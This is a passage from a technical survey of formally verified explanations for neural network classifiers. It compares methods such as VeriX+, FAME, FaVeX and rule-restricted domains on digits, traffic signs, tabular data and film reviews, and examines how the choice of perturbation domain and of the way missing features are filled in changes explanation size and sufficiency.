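For digits, a random order makes the explanation 63% larger and the incomplete verifier makes it 83% larger, although the domain is the same in every row. For traffic signs, both effects are below 10%. Wu and colleagues attribute the verifier's smaller effect there to the smaller epsilon, at which simple bounds are often tight enough for a proof.

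With an incomplete verifier, then, a larger epsilon adds pixels to the explanation both by allowing new counterexamples and by leaving more tests undecided. *FAME* wrongly describes explanation size as "inversely related" to epsilon. It attributes this to larger ranges loosening the bounds, but looser bounds free fewer pixels and so make the explanation larger.

The order of the tests can matter even more than in the table. De Palma and colleagues explained a network's classifications of traffic signs at an epsilon of 10%. The network had 100 hidden units. The explanations averaged 851.6 pixels with VeriX's order and 287.0 with their own. To set their order, they let one pixel vary at a time and compute a lower bound on the chosen class's lead over its closest rival. They then test the pixels with the highest bounds first.

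In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues use a similar order for VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, ranking pixels by a lower bound on the chosen class's score. For one traffic-sign network at 1%, this reduced the average explanation size from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels. But the bounds depend on epsilon, so changing epsilon can change the order of the tests as well as the domain. An experiment meant to isolate the domain's effect would have to keep the order fixed.

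### The same epsilon on different networks

Whether an epsilon counts as large can depend on the network. De Palma and colleagues found that traffic-sign explanations averaged 352.3 pixels at an epsilon of 5% for a network with 20 hidden units, but 287.0 pixels at 10% for the network with 100. The explanations were smaller despite the doubled epsilon because the larger network was more robust.

The VeriX+ experiments show the same effect for training. Wu and colleagues trained one digit network normally and another partly on images altered to fool it. With an allowed range of 5%, the explanation was empty for 4% of the images that the normal network classified correctly and for 52.3% of those that the other network classified correctly. Their average explanation sizes, which exclude empty explanations, are 177.2 pixels for the normal network and 128.2 for the other, a reduction of 28%. Counting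 empty explanations as zero pixels gives averages of about 170 and 61, a reduction of 64%.

This way of averaging also hides part of the effect of epsilon. As epsilon shrinks, short explanations become empty and drop out of the average, so the average may fall slowly or even rise. Reports of explanation sizes should therefore include the share of explanations that were empty.

Explanation size can still be useful when the epsilon and the network stay the same. For the normally trained network, explanations averaged 398.9 pixels when the network was wrong, more than twice the average for correct decisions. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot errors from explanation size and the network's confidence. It was right for 82% of digits and 73% of traffic signs, where the network had misclassified half of the collected images. They also gave a digit network photographs and traffic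 signs, which it hadn't been trained to recognise. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a traffic sign did about 98% of the time. An overseer could treat a large explanation as a warning without checking which pixels it contains.

### Faster ways to the same explanation

Some improvements shorten the computation without changing the explanation. VeriX+ tests half of the remaining pixels at once. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, all the pixels in that half become free. Otherwise, VeriX+ splits the group and tests the parts. This keeps the order of the pixels, so the result is the same as testing them one by one. For a digit network, this reduced the average time from 398.9 to 46.3 seconds, while the average explanation size stayed at 105.7 pixels.

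The abstraction-refinement method of Bassan and colleagues saves time by checking a smaller network. It merges units that behave similarly and replaces their effect with a range that includes every value they could produce. The smaller network gives each class a range of scores that contains the original network's score. If the lowest score of the chosen class is above the highest score of every other class, the fixed features are sufficient for both networks.

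If the ranges overlap, the method looks for a counterexample on the small network and tries it on the original. If the original also changes its decision, the feature has to stay fixed. If not, the method splits some of the merged units and checks again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three input features and two classes. With only feature 3 fixed, merging three units gives the chosen class a range of 17 to 59 and the other class a range of 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Merging only two of the units gives ranges of 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, and this proves that feature 3 is sufficient.

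The new method's reported explanations are smaller than the standard method's: 204.4 pixels instead of 408.7 for digits, 308.2 instead of 448.7 for colour photographs, and 230.6 instead of 502.4 for traffic signs. The difference comes from a time limit, not from a change in what the explanations claim. Pixels that a method has not tested when time runs out remain in the explanation, and the new method tests more pixels before then. Bassan and colleagues prove that without a limit both methods produce the same explanation. The new method took between 36% and 56% less time.

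### Limiting how many pixels vary at once

*FAME* also aims to speed up the search, but it does so by introducing extra domains. An overseer needs to know whether these weaken the guarantee. *FAME* starts from an ordinary epsilon-ball, with an epsilon of 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs. Within the ball, it considers only images in which at most *m* pixels differ from the original:

$$\Omega^m(v) = \{x : \|x - v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ x_i \ne v_i \ \text{for at most } m \text{ features } i\}.$$

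The infinity sign means that distance is measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate. A smaller domain allows tighter bounds, which can let the method free more pixels. Once the method has freed a group of pixels *A*, it lets all of *A* and at most *m* other pixels vary, recomputes the bounds and looks for another group. It tries different values of *m* and stops when it finds no more pixels to free.

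A guarantee that held only when at most *m* pixels changed would be much weaker. In the three-feature model at an epsilon of 0.45, no single feature can reverse the decision, because even lowering *x*₁ reduces the margin of 2 by only 1.8. With *m* = 1, the empty set would count as sufficient, but changing all three features together reduces the margin by 2.7 and reverses the decision.

The method avoids this problem by freeing at most *m* pixels at a time. Any image in the epsilon-ball that differs from the original only on *A* and the newly freed group differs on at most *m* pixels outside *A*, so the bounds cover it. The final guarantee therefore holds for the whole epsilon-ball, with all the free pixels varying at once. In the three-feature example, the method would free features 2 and 3 and keep feature 1. Only epsilon changes the claim, since *m* just helps with the computation. The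 size check in the published pseudocode would mistakenly let a group grow to *m* + 1 pixels, but the argument needs a limit of *m*.

On four small networks, the method took 5 to 9 seconds per image, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for VeriX+. Its explanations were smaller on three networks and larger on the fourth, with 332.7 pixels compared with 313.4. Some of the smaller explanations may contain unnecessary pixels, because the method relies on bounds alone. A VeriX+ explanation may be larger even if no pixel can be dropped from it, because the order in which VeriX+ tests pixels led to a different set.

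*FAME* also reports results for ResNet-2B, a network for colour photographs with several thousand units and connections that skip layers. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. At an epsilon of 2/255, or two brightness levels, a single round freed an average of 5.5 of 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The reported average for the full procedure is lower, at 241, even though its extra step can only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different sets of images. An average of 476 freed pixels would leave about 548 in the explanation, while an average of 241 would leave 783.

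### When the verifier cannot decide

When De Palma and colleagues leave undecided pixels free in later tests, they call the result a verifier-optimal explanation. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts the pixels into three groups:

- Invariant pixels can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the decision stays the same.
- Unknown pixels are those for which the verifier reached no answer.
- Counterfactual pixels each have a counterexample, which the verifier found with the invariant and unknown pixels also free.

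The explanation consists of the unknown and counterfactual pixels. Fixing both groups guarantees the decision throughout the same epsilon-ball as before. However, a counterexample now has a different meaning, since it may depend on unknown pixels that the explanation also lists.

In the nine-feature breast cancer example, the standard algorithm returns {6, 7, 9}. When FaVeX leaves the undecided feature 7 free, the verifier finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, and the explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}. Feature 8 is unnecessary, since {6, 7, 9} is sufficient. The counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7, because the verifier had proved the decision safe with 7 fixed and 8 free.

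Feature 8 should not be in a verifier-optimal explanation. By definition, such an explanation includes a feature only if the verifier cannot prove the decision safe after freeing that feature along with the invariant ones, and the verifier can prove this for feature 8. FaVeX's output is still a sufficient set, but De Palma and colleagues' own example contradicts their theorem that the output is always verifier-optimal.

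The new definition still brings a large practical gain. For a digit network with about 230,000 units, the standard algorithm took four hours per image and found no counterexamples. Its explanations averaged 452 pixels, all undecided. With the new definition, FaVeX took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples. In one image, these pixels pointed to a recognisable way of turning one digit into another.

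### How large a network can be

The following table lists one or two results for each method. "Units" counts only hidden units that apply a nonlinear function, since these make verification hard.

| Method | Images and epsilon | Units | Average pixels in explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | digits, 5% | 20 | 180.6 | 175 seconds |
| VeriX | traffic signs, 0.5% | 20 | 357.0 | 14 minutes |
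| VeriX+ | digits, 5% | 20 | 100.8 | 42 seconds |
| VeriX+ | traffic signs, 1% | 20 | 355.8 | 4 minutes |
| Abstraction-refinement | digits, 1% | 1,400 | 204.4 (100-second limit) | 2 minutes without limit |
| Abstraction-refinement | colour photographs, 0.1% | over 32,000 | 308.2 (1,000-second limit) | 20 minutes without limit |
| FAME | digits, 5% | 20 | 122.1 | 6 seconds |
| FAME | colour photographs, 0.8% | several thousand | 548 or 783 | 32 minutes |
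| FaVeX | digits, 25% | 230,000 | 456.7 | 74 minutes |
| FaVeX | colour photographs, 6.3% | 230,000 | 733.3 | 109 minutes |

Explanation sizes are not comparable from row to row, even where the images and epsilon match. FAME reports that VeriX+ explanations averaged 280.2 and 159.8 pixels on FAME's digit networks at an epsilon of 5%, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 179.5 and 100.8.

The largest network in the table has 17.2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its results are averages over only three images per data set. De Palma and colleagues took the network from research on networks trained to be easy to verify. They used epsilons of 25% for digits and 16/255 for photographs, although the network was trained to withstand only 20% for digits and 2/255 for photographs. At smaller epsilons, many of the explanations might have been empty.

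In 2023, Wu and colleagues already used an incomplete verifier to explain traffic signs for a network with about 106,000 units, though each image took more than two hours. The newer methods have mainly reduced the time and recovered some counterexamples. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could produce explanations without superfluous features only for networks of 20 to 60 units. They describe even their own largest networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

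## Experiments on tables and text: realistic inputs and ways of filling in features

Shrinking an epsilon-ball shortens an explanation but does not make the remaining inputs more realistic. With tabular data, an analyst can exclude combinations of values that never occur together. Yu and colleagues measured how much this changes explanations, using rules their program found in the training data.

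They took 24 public data sets and divided the numerical columns into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions. They explained three kinds of model. Decision lists try a series of if-then rules in order, boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and binarized neural networks have weights with only two possible values. Average accuracy on test data was between 76% and 80%.

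### Rules found in the data

The program uses a solver to find if-then rules one column at a time. After finding a rule, it blocks other wordings of the same rule. For example, "every husband is married" and "nobody unmarried is a husband" exclude the same people, so finding both would waste time. With a limit of five conditions per rule, the program found an average of 1,964 rules per data set. It finished within 30 seconds on 59 of the 62 versions.

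Yu and colleagues then computed up to 20 of the smallest explanations for every test row, with and without the rules. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation for three data sets.

| Data | Model | Abductive, all combinations | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, all combinations | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
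| income | boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| income | binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| reoffending | decision list | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| reoffending | boosted trees | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| reoffending | binarized network | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| lending | boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
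| lending | binarized network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The rules removed between 43% and 60% of the features from abductive explanations on the income data. The income table has overlapping columns, such as marital status, relationship and sex, so one value often determines another. For boosted trees on the lending data, the explanations had only two features to begin with, and the rules removed little.

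The contrastive explanations grew, as the theorems on smaller domains predict. When every combination of feature values was allowed, changing a single value could reverse almost every decision of a decision list, but some of those changes created a person unlike anyone in the training data. In some cases the smallest contrastive explanation grew from one feature to 14 or 15. In theory, a rule can also eliminate a contrastive explanation without leaving a larger one in its place, as in the odd-or-even example, but Yu and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

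On average, the rules sped up the search for abductive explanations only for decision lists (from 2 milliseconds to 1) and binarized networks (from 196 to 152). For boosted trees, the average time rose from 80 milliseconds to 82.

### What a rule with exceptions does to a proof

On held-out rows, the average rule was right 99.08% of the time, so the proof behind an explanation can leave out some real people.

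The 99% figure applies to one rule at a time, and the program uses about 2,000 rules. If each rule fails on 0.9% of held-out rows, the average row breaks 18 rules. Those violations could be concentrated in a few unusual rows or spread over nearly all rows. The average accuracy of the rules is therefore consistent with anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100% of real people falling outside the perturbation domain.

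Yu and colleagues reply by listing the rules that each explanation depends on, and this list helps more than they claim. An explanation that depends on three rules holds for everyone who obeys those three, even if they break other rules. If each of the three fails for 1% of people, the guarantee excludes at most 3% of people.

However, those people may be concentrated among the ones the explanation describes. In the earlier census example, the explanation "male and not in a family" depended on the rule that every man who is not in a family is separated. Only men outside a family can break this rule. If 1% of all people break it and such men make up 10% of the population, the guarantee leaves out one in ten of the men the explanation describes.

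Some rules are also harder to judge than "every husband is married", which anyone can check. On a second reoffending data set, when Yu and colleagues set no limit on rule length, more than a quarter of the rules that explanations relied on had six or seven conditions. They also suggest testing the rules on held-out data and discarding those that fail too often, which would help when readers don't know enough to judge a rule themselves.

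### Scores for LIME, SHAP and Anchors

The same rules affect whether explanations produced without a proof count as sufficient. Anchors returns a set of features directly, but LIME and SHAP score every feature, so for those two Yu and colleagues treated the features whose scores favoured the decision as the explanation. They then checked whether each set was sufficient, first over all combinations of values and then over only those that obey the rules.

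| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The explanations and models are the same before and after each arrow. Shrinking the domain could only raise the scores, but the increase is strikingly large. Most of the failures that earlier work had counted against Anchors and SHAP depended on inputs that the rules exclude. The rules also exclude some real people, so the new scores are somewhat too high.

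SHAP's lead does not mean it identifies the important features best. A method that listed every feature would score 100%, and most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained superfluous features.

Wang and colleagues filled in the free features of the income data using the distribution learned by their probabilistic circuit. Anchors' explanations, which had about two features, kept the decision with an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.66 on digits. Such an explanation can still count as incorrect in Yu and colleagues' test, because one permitted counterexample is enough, however rare.

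### Three ways to fill in a digit

Rules and learned distributions are both meant to keep inputs realistic. The baseline, probabilistic and worst-case definitions of sufficiency allow simpler ways of filling in features. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues scored the same explanations under all three definitions.

They also trained networks to produce explanations themselves. Such a network has two outputs, the decision and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the explanation consists of the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other features filled in. A penalty applies if the decision changes, and another grows with the size of the explanation. Bassan and colleagues trained a separate network for each way of filling in:

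- For the worst-case definition, an attack searches for the most damaging values within 0.12 of the original brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- For the probabilistic definition, the values are random.
- For the baseline definition, every free pixel turns black.

The next table shows the results for handwritten digits. SIS is an older method that searches for small sufficient subsets. Anchors and SIS explain an ordinary network, whereas the methods in the last three rows each explain their own specially trained network.

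| Method | Pixels kept | Passes the attack | Passes random fills | Passes black fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.10% |
| trained with the attack | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| trained with random fills | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| trained with black fills | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

An auditor would call Anchors nearly perfect after testing it only with the attack and useless after testing it only with black fills, though both measurements would be correct.

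For the network trained with the attack, the explanation keeps about 11 of 784 pixels, mainly because small changes rarely affect the decision, as with the empty explanations in the epsilon-ball experiments. Within a range of 0.12, white strokes stay nearly white and the background stays nearly black, so the free pixels still show the whole digit. The small explanation therefore doesn't show that the network could recognise a digit from 11 pixels.

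Black fills remove the digit, which is why the network trained on them keeps about 186 pixels. But background pixels are already black, so filling them with black changes nothing, and an explanation without superfluous pixels can never include them. A test with black fills therefore could not detect the reliance on an empty background that Wu and colleagues had suggested.

### Passing a test without a proof

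None of the percentages in the table comes from a verifier. The worst-case test is an attack that starts at a random image within the range and takes ten steps of 0.01, each in a direction meant to change the decision. Together they move a pixel by at most 0.1, so the attack cannot cross the range from one edge to the other. If the attack finds no counterexample, one may still exist.

The results suggest that the attack misses some counterexamples. According to Bassan and colleagues, the random fills for digits also stay within a bounded range. If that range is the same as the attack's, any random fill that changes the decision is also a counterexample for the worst-case test. Anchors' explanations should then pass the attack no more often than they pass random fills, but they pass the attack 97.51% of the time and random fills 91.06%. In that case, at least 6% of them would have passed the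 attack despite having a counterexample that random sampling found.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* formally verified only 25% of Anchors' digit explanations at an epsilon of 0.01. The networks differ, but a 97.51% pass rate over a range 12 times as wide is little evidence that a proof would succeed.

Training a separate network for each definition also makes the explanation sizes hard to compare. On small colour photographs, Bassan and colleagues repeated the training at different ranges. The explanations kept 10.2% of the pixels at a range of 0.01, 0.91% at 0.05, and 12.99% at 0.12. For a single network, the smallest sufficient set cannot shrink as the range grows, but here the network changed along with the range, so the sizes depend on both.

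"Random fills" can also be defined differently, depending on the range of values allowed. On the same photographs, explanations trained and tested with random values within 0.12 of the original kept 9.40% of the pixels and passed 87.92% of the time. When the random values could cover the whole brightness scale, explanations kept 50.75% of the pixels and passed only 15.95% of the time. A pass rate therefore means little without the range. More generally, Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that no single definition fully captures a model's internal behaviour.

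### Film reviews with missing words

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. For BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, the usual choice is the mask symbol that replaced those words during training. Bassan and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to explain their own classifications of film reviews, one with the mask symbol as the fill and the other with random words.

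| Method | Words kept | Passes with mask symbols | Passes with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.60% | 89.10% |
| Anchors, filling in similar words | 1.16% | 23.37% | 89.14% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% |
| trained with mask symbols | 28.96% | 98.05% | 75.70% |
| trained with random words | 49.70% | 77.70% | 95.67% |

Anchors looks better here with random words than with mask symbols. It did not finish within ten minutes for about a fifth of the reviews. The gain from special training depends on the test. With mask symbols, SIS on an ordinary network does almost as well and keeps fewer words.

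Bassan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a negative review whose writer found the film "really hard", described "wandering off the tv" and advised readers not to bother. When mask symbols replace the other words, the explanation includes "don't" and "off". When random words replace them, it includes "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". Mask symbols don't contradict "don't", so a single negative word can be enough. Random words may include praise, so the explanation needs longer negative phrases to outweigh it. Both explanations are plausible, but they identify different words as the ones that made the review negative.

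A version that keeps more words can still fail the other test. The version trained with random words keeps nearly half of each review, yet it fails the mask-symbol test more than a fifth of the time. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the version trained with random words passes 93.12% of the mask-symbol tests, while the version trained with mask symbols passes only 44.81% of the random-word tests.

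### Inputs the model never learned to read

A review with most of its words blanked out or replaced at random is unlike anything in an ordinary model's training for the task. Researchers had worried about this for years before Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explained the harm more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose somebody uses a sentiment dictionary to train BERT to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a label, a tool replaces the word with the mask symbol and measures how much the model's confidence changes. But the mask symbol was not in the dictionary, so the model learned no label for it from the data. The model's response to the symbol depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights, and so does the explanation.

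People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues borrow the term "socially misaligned" from Jacovi and Goldberg for an explanation that conveys something other than what people expect.

To find out which fills are least unusual for a model, they trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask symbol or made the model ignore the missing positions. Replacing the numerical code of each missing word with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol did.

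The most realistic fill was among the worst at preserving accuracy. Hase and colleagues used a language model to propose plausible replacement words and averaged the predictions over them. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best fill. They treat lost accuracy as a sign that an input is unlike the model's training data, but this fill may also lower accuracy by changing what the text means. A plausible replacement can turn a bad review into a good one, and a model that classifies the new text correctly is then marked wrong.

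To fix this, they added a copy of every training text with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of filling in the missing words.

The explanations' scores also changed, often for the worse. One score measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the explanation's words, so lower is better. On the sentence-comparison task, the loss for Anchors rose from 11.93 points with ordinary models to 30.96 with the retrained ones. For a plain random search, it rose from −1.54 to 15.38. The negative number means that the few words the search found made an ordinary model more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make good scores easier to reach,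 because fragments that push the model to an extreme are easier to find.

Bassan and colleagues object that removing words at random does not settle which words to remove or how many, and may hide words the model needs. They instead train the network to select what to keep.

### Changing the model or changing the test

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) introduced masked fine-tuning, which makes text with mask symbols a familiar input for the model, and added a statistical check that this has worked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) moved masking to the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring hidden words, with the share of hidden words varying from none to all. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a missing word using a kind of input the model has seen throughout training. The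 model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This makes the model's response to a missing word meaningful, but it does not do the same for its response to a different word in the same place. Madsen and colleagues require only that the model has been trained on the kind of change the explanation uses, so they make one perturbation domain familiar to the model and prove nothing about others.

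Retraining also changes the model, which is a problem for an auditor assessing a system already in use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore keep the model unchanged and vary the test. For seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts. They compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size, and its win rate is the share of these that it beat.

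For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-comparison task, explanations based on the model's attention won 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, its win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. In five of 28 combinations of model and data set, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence comparison, both tests gave about 77%, which is better evidence than either result alone.

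In 18 of 56 English settings with deletion, the explanation did worse than randomly selected words. Some of these explanations had ranked words such as "a" above "gorgeous". Scores without the random comparison would not have revealed the problem, because removing most of a text damages the model's answer whichever words remain.

Basu and Chakraborty present replacement as the more natural of the two tests, but their own example turns a phrase about a film into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not real text even though its words come from real texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests explanations that language models give of their own answers, avoids invented text by comparing each question with others from the same data set that differ in only a few features. Every altered input is therefore one that somebody wrote, but the test can only examine changes that the data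 set contains.

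## Experiments with changes of meaning: words, objects, concepts and internal parts

Blanking out words or replacing them with random ones produces text that nobody would write. Semantic perturbations are changes as people would describe them, such as the same scene in dimmer light or the same review with one word replaced by a synonym. They seem a better basis for an explanation, but they do not combine well with explanations made of pixels.

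### One pixel can fix the lighting

Suppose a photograph can change only by becoming brighter or darker as a whole. Every pixel then shifts by the same amount *t*, and the perturbation domain is

$$D(v) = \{v + t\,\mathbf{1} : |t| \le \tau\},$$

where **1** is an image with the value 1 in every pixel and τ is the largest shift. Take any image in this domain that agrees with the original on one pixel. That pixel has shifted by 0, so *t* is 0 and the image is the original. Any single pixel is therefore a sufficient set, whatever the model computes. If some permitted brightness changes the decision, a photograph with 1,024 pixels has 1,024 abductive explanations of one pixel each. Its only contrastive explanation contains all 1,024 pixels.

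These explanations are correct but useless, since the model may not use the pixel they name. Like the "standard income" field in the loan example, the pixel only reveals something else, here the lighting. Richer changes need only a few more pixels. If contrast can also vary, so that a pixel value *p* becomes *ap* + *b*, any two pixels with different values determine *a* and *b* and are therefore sufficient together. Under small rotations, a pixel in the middle of a black background stays black, so fixing it rules out nothing, while fixing a pixel on an edge rules out almost every rotation. Whether a pixel is sufficient then depends mostly on the picture and hardly on the model.

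One remedy is to change only the free pixels. The resulting images are unnatural mixtures, such as a bright street with scattered dark pixels from the original. The remedy can also make the deletion algorithm return pixels that the explanation does not need. For example, a model might read two pixels and give decision 1 if the first is more than 0.2 brighter than the second. The input is (0.6, 0.3), and the brightness can shift by up to 0.2. When both pixels are free, they shift together and the difference stays at 0.3, so the empty set is sufficient. When the first pixel is fixed, the second can brighten by 0.2, which reduces the difference to 0.1 and changes the decision. Adding a pixel to a sufficient set has therefore made it insufficient. The deletion algorithm starts with both pixels fixed, cannot free either one alone, and returns both, even though the empty set is sufficient.

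The other remedy is to explain the decision using features other than pixels, such as brightness or camera angle. For uniform brightening, a verifier only needs an extra layer, placed before the network, that computes the image from *t*. For more complicated changes, a generator (a network that produces images from a list of settings) could compute the image instead. With a single setting, the explanation is either empty or the setting itself, and an ordinary proof of robustness is enough to tell which. With several settings, the deletion algorithm works as usual and could find, for example, that the decision holds at this camera angle under any permitted lighting.

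Five published methods use words, prototypes, concepts, obstacles or network components as their units, instead of pixels or table columns. None verifies its explanations under changes in lighting, rotation or a generator's settings.

### From a proof to a claim about meaning

When the unit changes, a proof about one unit can be misread as a claim about another. Suppose a program proves that a review stays negative when certain numbers vary within certain ranges, and a person reads this as "the review stays negative whatever synonyms replace the other words". Let *H* be the set of inputs the person has in mind and *D* the domain the program checked. A set that is sufficient on *D* is also sufficient on any subset of *D*, so the proof supports the person's claim if *H* lies inside *D*. If some synonyms lie outside *D*, the proof doesn't cover them. If *D* contains all the synonyms and much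 more, the claim is true, but the explanation may name words that the claim doesn't need.

No verifier can check whether *H* lies inside *D*, because nobody has written *H* down. The claim has to be tested by other means, and it is much more plausible for some of the five units than for others.

### Boxes around neighbouring words

A network that classifies text first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, explained small networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The features are words, each with an embedding of five numbers. A word in the explanation keeps its embedding, and every other word can vary in one of two ways:

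- In an epsilon-ball, the embedding can move by up to epsilon in any direction.
- In a nearest-neighbour box, the program finds the *k* words with the closest embeddings and lets each of the five numbers range from its lowest to its highest value among them.

The epsilon-balls soon gave trivial results as epsilon grew. At an epsilon of 0.1, the shortest explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review. La Malfa and colleagues appear to report the midpoints of ranges for different epsilons. If so, the shortest explanations had 0 to 10 words at an epsilon of 0.01, 1 to 10 at 0.05, and 5 to 10 at 0.1. Even with the faster of their two search methods, the longest computation took about 16 seconds at 0.01 and about 85 minutes at 0.1. They used boxes for most experiments because *k* was easier to interpret and tune than epsilon and verification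 was faster.

Each box contains the boxes for smaller *k*, so the shortest explanation can only stay the same or grow as *k* increases. A box and a ball usually overlap without either containing the other, so explanation lengths at *k* = 15 and at an epsilon of 0.1 are not comparable.

If ten words are free and each has 15 permitted neighbours, a proof over boxes shows that the label is the same for all of the roughly 577 billion combinations. The box also contains points that belong to no word. With two-dimensional embeddings, neighbours at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a box that includes (1, 1), even if no word is there. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners. Because the proof must also cover these extra points, it is stronger than necessary, and an explanation may include a word only because of a counterexample that nobody could write.

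Neighbours in the embedding need not be close in meaning, because La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which pulls words with the same sentiment together. The neighbours of "gorgeously" are therefore likely to be other words of praise, and a true synonym could be missing if it rarely occurred in positive reviews. Short explanations are also easier to obtain with these neighbours, since replacing one word of praise with another is unlikely to change the prediction to negative. An embedding trained for a different purpose would give different neighbours and possibly a different explanation.

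The comparison with Anchors shows how much an explanation's sufficiency depends on whether it is tested over a box or over Anchors' own replacements. For fully connected networks, Anchors' explanations kept the label for 99.6% of its own altered film reviews and 97.5% of its altered tweets. Only 12.5% of the explanations for reviews and 7.5% of those for tweets were sufficient over boxes with *k* = 15. For convolutional networks and *k* = 25, the shares were 0% and 5.4%. La Malfa and colleagues find this surprising, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors considers. But Anchors tries only real words, and some of the counterexamples in the boxes may be points between words. The experiment does not distinguish these from counterexamples that are real words. A program could do so by checking whether any real replacement also reverses the label.

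The same tools can test whether a decision depends on words that should not matter, such as an actor's name. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if every sufficient set contains at least one protected word. A single call to the verifier can check this by fixing all the other words and testing whether varying the protected ones can change the label. They found this dependence on names in a review of an Austin Powers film at *k* = 27 and in a review of *Frida* at *k* = 375. The second result is hard to interpret because a box around 375 words probably contains many that are not names, so the network may be reacting to an insult in place of a name. To test for bias towards particular people, an auditor would need a domain that contains only names.

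### Prototypes inside an image classifier

Some image classifiers produce their own explanations. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, divides an image into a grid and represents each part by a vector. It compares these vectors with prototypes, which are vectors taken from training images, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The score of each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The usual explanation shows the prototypes, often ten, with the highest similarities.

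Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask whether the displayed prototypes guarantee the decision. Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
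| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor class scores 47 and the royal class 115, so the network chooses royal. An explanation that shows only the top prototype establishes only that the royal beak has similarity 8 and that no other prototype exceeds 8. But if the emperor beak had similarity 6 and the neck patch 7, the same explanation would still apply, and the emperor class would win by 137 to 115.

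Adding the second prototype is enough to guarantee the decision. The explanation then fixes the royal beak at 8 and the emperor neck patch at 3, and no other similarity can exceed 3. In the worst case for the royal class, the emperor beak and the black back reach 3 and the royal crest falls to 0, but royal still scores 95 against 81 for emperor. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor class and is in the explanation only because its rank caps the remaining similarities, so a reader would be wrong to take it as a reason for the decision.

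Soria and colleagues also use the geometry of the vectors. If part of an image lies at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype lies at distance 5 from another, then the triangle inequality puts the image part between 3 and 7 from the second prototype. Each known distance therefore limits the image part's distances to all the other prototypes. An explanation of this kind is a list of pairs, each containing an image position and a prototype. The program adds pairs until the limits guarantee the decision, then removes any that the guarantee does not require. The program does not need a general-purpose solver. The table gives average sizes for both methods.

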